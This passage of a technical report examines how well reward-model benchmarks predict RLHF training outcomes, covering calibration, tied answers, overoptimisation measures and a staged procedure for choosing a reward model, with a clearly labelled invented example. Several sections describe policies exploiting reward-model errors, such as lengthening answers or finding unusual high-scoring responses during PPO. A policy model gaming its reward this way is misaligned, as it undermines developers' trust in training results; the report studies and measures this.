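| Benchmark | Verdict accuracy, all models | Combined score, all models | Verdict accuracy, without RRM-32B | Combined score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Without RRM-32B, the combined score still leads, but only narrowly on HelpSteer3. Leaving out the two R-Align models as well reverses the order on HelpSteer3, with 0.92 for verdict accuracy and 0.42 for the combined score. Four data points are too few to settle anything, but they show how much the result depends on one failed run and on the team's own method.

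There is better evidence that training on verdicts alone can make the reasoning worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Even so, the policy trained with this version scored 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 for the unmodified model. The R-Align version had a wrong-reason share of 29.2%, and the policy trained with it scored 61.7.

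The measure depends heavily on Gemini, which both wrote the references and graded the explanations. Gemini's own explanations failed in 1.6% to 5.6% of its correct verdicts, the lowest rates of any model tested, perhaps partly because it grades reasoning like its own more favorably. On 53 explanations that people also checked, Gemini's grades agreed well with theirs (F1 score of 0.90). But an explanation can also fail because its reason, though valid, differs from the reference, and the reasons a model writes down aren't necessarily what produced its verdict.

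### Equally good answers and misplaced confidence

Ordinary test pairs have a better response and a worse one, so they don't show how a reward model scores two equally good responses. For example, a model could score "red" slightly above "green" as a colour of the rainbow and still score every right answer above every wrong one.

Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often a model gives each answer. Suppose "red" and "green" are both correct, the starting model says them equally often, and the reward model scores "red" 0.1 higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the policy with the highest penalised reward multiplies the odds of "red" by e^(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, so it says "red" 88% of the time. With a gap of 0.25, it says "red" over 99% of the time. Its answers are still correct, but nearly all of them are the same.

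The Ties items in RewardBench 2 test for this, and scores on them range from 67% to 91% among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B gets 96.6% on the Focus items, which test whether an answer is on topic, but only 67.4% on Ties. Training data can make a big difference. The best reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4% with Tulu data, 56.0% with Skywork data and 87.6% with both.

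Nobody has shown that a better Ties score leads to a better policy. Depending on the training data, the best reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored between 69% and 76% on Ties, and the best ones built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored between 56% and 61%. But the Tulu-based reward models generally trained better policies in PPO. The policy was also a Tulu model, and its mismatch with the Llama-based reward models could easily have hidden any benefit of a higher Ties score. The PPO results also come mostly from tests with a single right answer, which wouldn't show whether the policy's answers had become less varied.

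A related fault is poor calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% chance of being best turn out to be best 70% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured this for reward models on RewardBench 2, leaving out the Ties items. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two items. They then sorted the predictions into ten bins by probability and calculated the expected calibration error:

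error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |average predicted probability − share that were right|.

If a reward model gives a group of responses a 90% chance of being right and only 70% of them are, that group adds 0.2 times its share of the predictions to the expected calibration error.

Thies and colleagues found that well-calibrated reward models tend to be accurate, though not always. The correlation was strongest for the overall benchmark score and, among individual areas, for Focus and Safety. It was weakest for Math and instruction following, where a small mistake can make a whole response wrong. They suggest that confidence predicts correctness less well on such tasks.

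Accuracy doesn't measure calibration because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If every score is twice as large as it should be, PPO behaves as if the KL penalty were half as strong, and a developer can compensate by doubling β. But no single β can correct a reward model that is overconfident about some kinds of prompt and underconfident about others, so PPO would push the policy too hard on the prompts where the reward model is overconfident. Thies and colleagues didn't train any policies, so it remains unknown how much this harms training in practice.

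RewardBench 2 also can't test calibration against human disagreement, because each item has fixed labels that treat a response as simply right or wrong.

### Which faults can newer benchmarks catch?

Fixed test items can catch most of these faults once someone knows what to look for. RM-Bench detects reward models that let style outweigh correctness, and reWordBench detects verdicts that depend on wording. The Ties items reveal large arbitrary preferences. Checking calibration requires only the scores a reward model gives on an existing benchmark. Lai and colleagues' check on reasoning also uses existing pairs, and it flagged RRM-32B without anyone having to train a policy.

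A reward model can pass these tests and still have the fault. Suppose it gives a short right answer 3.0, a long right answer 3.4 and a long wrong answer 1.4. It passes RM-Bench's hard comparison, because 3.0 is more than 1.4, but a policy still gains 0.4 points by making a correct answer longer. RM-Bench could detect this because it has three versions of every right answer, but its accuracy score doesn't compare them with one another.

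The hardest faults to catch are the ones nobody has thought of. A benchmark designer who knows about the apology case can add apologies to right and wrong answers and see whether the scores change, but before that case the designer would have had no particular reason to try apologies rather than thousands of other phrases. Wu and colleagues wrote their 28 changes by hand, without tailoring them to any reward model, and they expect tailored changes to do more harm. Reinforcement learning does tailor a language model's answers to a particular reward model, so it can find weaknesses that handwritten changes miss.

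The responses a policy finds when trained against a reward model can be very different from ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues took responses that a policy produced during training and sorted them by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model. They then compared the responses' hidden states, the internal representations a language model computes as it reads them. The average similarity was 0.75 between normal responses and 0.67 between exploiting ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. A benchmark made of ordinary chatbot answers will contain few exploiting responses. A developer has to optimise a policy against the reward model, at least briefly, and read the highest-scoring responses to find them.

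## Which tests predict training better, and how should a reward model be chosen?

The most predictive tests compare a correct response with several wrong ones that have a similar style and come from many different models. Most of the evidence comes from maths problems and best-of-N sampling. No benchmark predicts PPO results well enough to replace training runs. A developer can use benchmarks to shorten the list of reward models, then test those that remain on responses from the policy.

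### One right answer and nine wrong ones

RewardBench's maths pairs contain clues to the correct solution besides the format of the final answer. A person wrote each correct solution, and a version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the incorrect one. People tend to skip steps, so their solutions average 219 tokens, compared with 407 for step-by-step solutions by a language model. A reward model can therefore pick the correct solution because it is shorter.

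*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH to remove these differences. For each problem, a language model wrote out the correct solution step by step, and several models supplied nine incorrect ones. A reward model passes a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, so random guessing would pass about 10% of problems.

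*AceMath* (2024), a paper on maths models, reports that ArmoRM, InternLM2 and other reward models got over 95% of RewardBench's maths pairs right but only 20% to 37% of the newer RewardMATH test. The format explains part of the drop, since a model that is right on 95% of pairs would rank the correct answer above all nine wrong ones only 63% of the time if its mistakes were independent (0.95⁹). The rest must come from harder comparisons.

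The ranking changed too. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b was near the top on RewardBench, but on RewardMATH it scored lower than the model that came last on RewardBench. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N sampling also quickly overoptimised the Oasst model. They report that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimised policies, while scores on RewardBench's maths pairs hardly correlate with them.

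### Which features of a test matter?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, tested which parts of the design made the difference. It used 14 public reward models, including some that score each step of a solution separately. Each model chose among up to 1,024 responses to each of 500 maths problems, and did this separately for two policies.

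For each reward model, the team fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula to two curves. One curve, g, shows how the reward model's own score rises as N grows. The other, f, shows true quality. They defined the degree of overoptimisation as

γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f).

If the two curves coincide, γ is 0. If the area under the true curve is 2 and the area between the curves is 1, γ is 0.5. The team measured true quality in two ways. The figures below use the simpler one, which is the share of chosen answers that were correct.

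Reward models with a low γ gave better results in best-of-64 and in PPO, where r² was above 0.7. The statistic r² is the square of the Pearson correlation, and it gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. But measuring γ means scoring over 500,000 responses per reward model, so the team looked for a cheap test that tracks it. They tried 16 designs, all using the same maths problems. The table shows how closely nine of them tracked γ for each policy:

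| Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | r² with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r² with Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a person | 1 by GPT-4 without RLHF (as in RewardBench) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| By a person | 1 by a random model | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 by a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 | 0.07 |
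| 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution (as in RM-Bench) | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 by random models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 by random models (as in RewardMATH) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 by random models | 3 by random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Making the right and wrong solutions look alike mattered most. For the first policy, rewriting only the correct solution raised r² from 0.03 to 0.18, changing only the source of the incorrect one raised it to 0.25, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

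Adding wrong answers also helped, though three gave most of the benefit. The wrong answers had to come from different models, because tests that used three styles of the same wrong answer tracked γ poorly. This is evidence against using RM-Bench's format to predict training, though the format is good at revealing a bias towards style.

With 14 reward models, the 95% interval is 0 to about 0.42 for an r² of 0.03, and about 0.81 to 0.98 for an r² of 0.94. The advantage of RewardMATH's format over RewardBench's is therefore much too large to be chance, but the differences among the last three designs could easily be chance. RewardMATH also benefited from using the same problems as γ, and from the fact that choosing one correct solution out of ten is nearly the same task as best-of-N.

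### When a test tracks overoptimisation too closely

Designs that tracked γ better usually predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point. One design had an r² close to 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while the best design for PPO reached more than 0.83. Kim and colleagues advise benchmark designers to use γ as a check and not as the goal, because γ depends on how the policy is optimised, so a benchmark tuned to match it may be valid only for that optimisation method.

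The reason is sound, but the figures support it only weakly. With 14 reward models, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.54 to 0.94 for the r² of 0.83 and 0.37 to 0.91 for the r² of 0.74.

The counting method also affected the results. One method gives a point only if every correct solution scores higher than every incorrect one, and the other averages the results of all the pairs. The all-or-nothing count tracked γ better, and it predicted best-of-N results better than it predicted PPO results. This makes sense because best-of-N uses only the top response, while PPO learns from the scores of all responses. A developer who plans to use PPO should look at both counts.

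The team tested the format with three right and three wrong answers on code and safety prompts, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. The format predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did in both areas. For safety, the Spearman correlation was above 0.6, but the r² was not significant. The team did not run PPO in either area.

Slides by Fudan NLP Lab, whose members built RMB, report a similar pattern outside maths. RMB's one-against-several lists generally correlated better with the results of aligned models than its pairs did, and RewardBench correlated poorly.

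### Personalized RewardBench

Some newer benchmarks were published with evidence that they predict training. For *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions. One answer follows a list of what a particular user wants and the other avoids everything on the list, but both are otherwise good. The best reward model was 76% accurate in its best area.

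Ma and colleagues then used six reward models for best-of-16 and for PPO without a KL penalty, with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger Qwen model judged the answers against each user's list. The accuracies below are averages over the benchmark's three areas:

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
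| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The starting policy scored 0.136. The least accurate reward model, only slightly better than guessing, trained the second-best policy. Two reward models with higher accuracy made the policy worse than before training.

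Ma and colleagues report that the benchmark predicts PPO results with a normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) of 0.93, which looks excellent, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.37. Both figures are correct because the two coefficients measure different things.

NDCG comes from research on search engines, where the top result matters most. Here it gives the six policies values of 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, from best to worst. It adds up these values in the order the benchmark ranks the policies, discounting lower places more, and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ranking. That total is 94.6, and ranking the best policy first contributes two thirds of it.

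The benchmark ranked InternLM2-7B first, and InternLM2-7B did train the best policy. That alone guarantees an NDCG of about 0.90, even if the other five reward models are ranked in reverse order. Because of this, and because a random ranking averages 0.70, the benchmark's NDCG of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. The two older benchmarks in the comparison scored 0.66 and 0.70, about the same as random.

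Spearman correlation treats every place alike:

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences in rank) / ( n(n² − 1) ).

For PPO, the squared rank differences add up to 22, so ρ is 1 − 132/210, or 0.37. InternLM2-1.8B, sixth on the benchmark and second in PPO, contributes 16 of the 22. With six reward models, a random ranking would give a ρ at least this high about a quarter of the time.

The paper also reports rank-biased overlap, which measures how much the tops of two lists have in common. The paper's benchmark scored 0.57, and both older benchmarks scored 0.37. The 0.2 difference equals the weight this measure gives to agreement on first place.

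The evidence is therefore one correct top pick, which a random guess would get right one time in six. The same reward model also came first in best-of-16, so the two experiments aren't independent successes. First place matters to someone who only wants the best reward model, but they would need to see the benchmark pick it correctly in several separate sets of reward models. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand examples per area, which makes the accuracies precise, but the comparison still includes only six reward models.

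### PRMB

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on counselling that uses cognitive behavioural therapy, drawing on 118 cases with six sessions each. The right answer is the counsellor's reply from the original case. In each wrong answer, a language model has planted a subtle fault, such as judging the client. Three therapists agreed with the labels on 86% to 94% of a sample.

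Four language models each wrote 16 replies to new prompts, and the reward models chose the best. The team measured quality with BERTScore, which used a language model's internal representations of words to calculate how similar the chosen reply was to a counsellor's reference reply. PRMB's ranking of the reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the results, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2.

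The reported p-values imply that the comparison included only nine reward models. With so few, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking can change the coefficient by 0.07, so the results don't show that PRMB predicts training better than RewardBench 2.

The measure of success is also close to the benchmark's own labels. A reward model does well on PRMB by preferring the counsellor's reply, and on BERTScore by choosing a reply similar to a counsellor's. One that simply favours counsellors' writing style would do well on both, whether or not its choices help clients. The team didn't train any policies, and they acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

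PRMB is still useful for showing that general rankings can mislead. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the top models on RewardBench 2, came 14th of 16 on PRMB.

### Narrowing the field

Training a policy with every candidate reward model is too expensive, so the procedure below narrows the list with quick tests and trains policies only with the candidates that remain. Separate experiments support the individual steps, but nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

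A developer can start by running a public benchmark and discarding the low-scoring reward models, which trained poor policies in the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues. Above about 50 on RewardBench 2, a higher score didn't mean a better policy, so there is no reason to keep only the top few. The PRMB results suggest that a benchmark for the developer's own field is also worth running, if one exists.

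Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of a leading reward model and train their own version instead of using the finished model, because reward models built on a different base from the policy did badly in PPO (the lineage effect). A recipe includes the preference data, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. For reward models built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, combining two datasets gave a RewardBench 2 score of 68.2, compared with 63.5 and 66.7 for each alone. With Tulu data, a second pass raised the score from 60.0 to 63.5, while a learning rate about seven times as high lowered it from 60.0 to 55.6.

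For PPO, the main benefits are probably that the reward model shares the policy's base and can be trained on the prompts the policy will see. If the data behind a leading model aren't public, the developer can test the finished model as it is. Nvidia's results show that a large reward model from another generation can work well.

### Testing on the policy's own responses

Benchmark responses mostly come from models other than the policy, so the next step is to label some of the policy's own responses. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) gives an example. The team had several language models solve maths problems and checked how often each reward model ranked these solutions and the reference solutions in the wrong order. They chose Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, whose error rate was 3.1% on solutions from Llama-3.2-3B and 2.8% on a harder set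 of 4,919 problems.

That method has a weakness. The reference solutions didn't come from the policy, so a reward model could get a low error rate by recognising who wrote each one. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies models that describe images, reports on a reward model that learned from pairs in which a person's caption was always better than the policy's. It got only 36% on a benchmark where both responses came from models. When it chose among the policy's captions, it picked ones with more invented details than a random choice would. Both the better and the worse response in each pair should therefore come from the policy.

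A reasonable sample is 300 prompts with 64 responses each. For each prompt, people rank four random responses plus the response each candidate reward model scored highest, or a program does the ranking if answers are checkable. The ranking includes the top-scoring responses because training pushes the policy towards them, and using several responses per prompt makes the result steadier.

The developer can use the labels to measure each candidate's accuracy on the policy's own responses. With 300 prompts, the margin of error is about 2 to 5 points, so small differences are weak evidence that one candidate is better. The developer should also check accuracy by type of prompt, because in PPE, accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted results best. If the reward model is generative, the developer can also apply Lai and colleagues' check of its reasoning at this stage.

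A developer can measure reward variance without labels by putting each candidate's scores on a common scale and calculating the variance over the 64 random responses to each prompt. Low variance suggests slow or noisy training, but high variance alone isn't a reason to choose a reward model. No tested formula combines accuracy and variance reliably, so it is safer to treat a low value of either as a warning sign.

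### Best-of-N at rising N

Best-of-N can reveal errors that are too rare to show up in a small sample. The developer generates one set of 256 responses per prompt, uses each candidate reward model to select the best of the first 4, 16, 64 and 256, and measures the quality of the selected responses. These values of N correspond to KL divergences of about 0.6, 1.8, 3.2 and 4.5 nats. If quality falls as N grows, the reward model is overrating some bad responses.

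The judge of response quality has to be independent of the reward models being compared. Duan and colleagues ran best-of-N with three reward models and up to 405 responses per prompt. As N grew, all three models gave higher scores to the responses they selected, and the standard Bradley-Terry model's scores rose the most. But a separate gold reward model scored the Bradley-Terry model's selections lowest. Human judges are the safest choice. A language model is cheaper, but it should come from a different family than the reward models and should not have labeled their training data.

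In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the reward model that was best at choosing among 16 answers to hard questions about images scored worst on the newer reward benchmarks.

A developer who only wants to use best-of-N can stop here and choose the winner, because the reward model will do the same job in use as in the test. The reward model doesn't need to be built on the same base model as the policy.

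### Short training runs

Reward models that do equally well in best-of-N can behave very differently in reinforcement learning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several reward models, all built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a smaller Llama policy and a gold reward. Three did about equally well in best-of-N, but in PPO two of the three soon made the policy worse, because the policy learned to exploit their errors.

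The last step is therefore to train the policy briefly with each of the two or three best candidates, using the same algorithm, prompts and KL penalty as the final run. At regular intervals, the independent judge compares the policy's responses with the starting model's, and the developer plots the result against KL divergence. Plotting it against training steps would favour reward models with high variance, because they move the policy faster.

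A short run has to go far enough, because some differences between reward models appear only later in PPO. A run that stops at 5 nats is weak evidence about a final run that will reach 20. A higher learning rate can get there sooner but may make training unstable. Each finalist also needs at least two runs, because similar reward models can get different results by chance.

### An invented example

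Suppose a team wants to train an assistant with PPO and has three candidate reward models. All the figures here are invented. Candidate A is an already trained model from the top of a leaderboard, built on another company's model. Candidate B uses A's recipe on the team's own base model. Candidate C is an older reward model that the team built on the same base as B, with less data.

| Test | A | B | C |
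|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 80 | 69 | 58 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | 72% | 70% | 62% |
| Reward variance | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Win rate of best-of-4 | 64% | 63% | 60% |
| Win rate of best-of-16 | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Win rate of best-of-64 | 76% | 76% | 63% |
| Win rate of best-of-256 | 77% | 79% | 56% |
| Win rate after PPO, at 5 nats | 57% | 60% | not run |
| Win rate after PPO, at 10 nats | 60% | 66% | not run |
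| Win rate after PPO, at 20 nats | 54% | 65% | not run |

Each win rate is the share of 500 prompts on which an independent judge prefers the result to an ordinary response from the starting model. Its margin of error is about 4 points.

All three candidates score well enough on RewardBench 2 to remain under consideration. C has the highest variance but the lowest accuracy, and its best-of-N results fall after N = 16, so the team drops it. The team can't distinguish A from B by accuracy or best-of-N results. A's low variance suggests slower training, but that isn't enough to rule it out.

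In the training runs, the gap between A and B is within the margin of error at 5 nats. By 20 nats, A's policy has lost most of its gain, while B's has kept nearly all of it. So the team chooses B and plans to stop the final run at about 10 nats, since going further brought no benefit. They would have picked A if they had chosen by leaderboard score, or C if they had chosen by variance. For best-of-N alone, A would have been as good as B and would have needed no training.

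### What the steps cost

Malik and colleagues report what their own experiments cost on Nvidia H100 chips. The best-of-N and short-run figures below are estimates based on theirs:

| Step | Cost for an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | About 8 minutes |
| Training a reward model from a recipe | 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data |
| Scoring 256 responses to each of 500 prompts | About 2 GPU-hours |
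| A short PPO run, one eighth of the full length | 96 GPU-hours |
| A full PPO run | 768 GPU-hours |

One full PPO run takes as much computing time as running RewardBench 2 about 5,800 times. Training a reward model with 70 billion parameters takes 1,280 GPU-hours, while running the benchmark on it takes about 30 minutes, so for large models it may save computing time to test an already trained one before training another.

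In the invented example, the team would use about 64 GPU-hours to train B, 6 for scoring and 384 for four short PPO runs, or roughly 450 in total. Three full runs, only one per candidate, would take about 2,300. Neither total includes generating and judging the responses. Labellers would also need 25 hours to rank responses to 300 prompts, at five minutes per prompt.

The procedure saves more GPU time when there are more candidates. Ten full runs would take 7,680 GPU-hours, while the procedure would take about 470 if only one candidate had to be trained from a recipe and only two reached the PPO stage.
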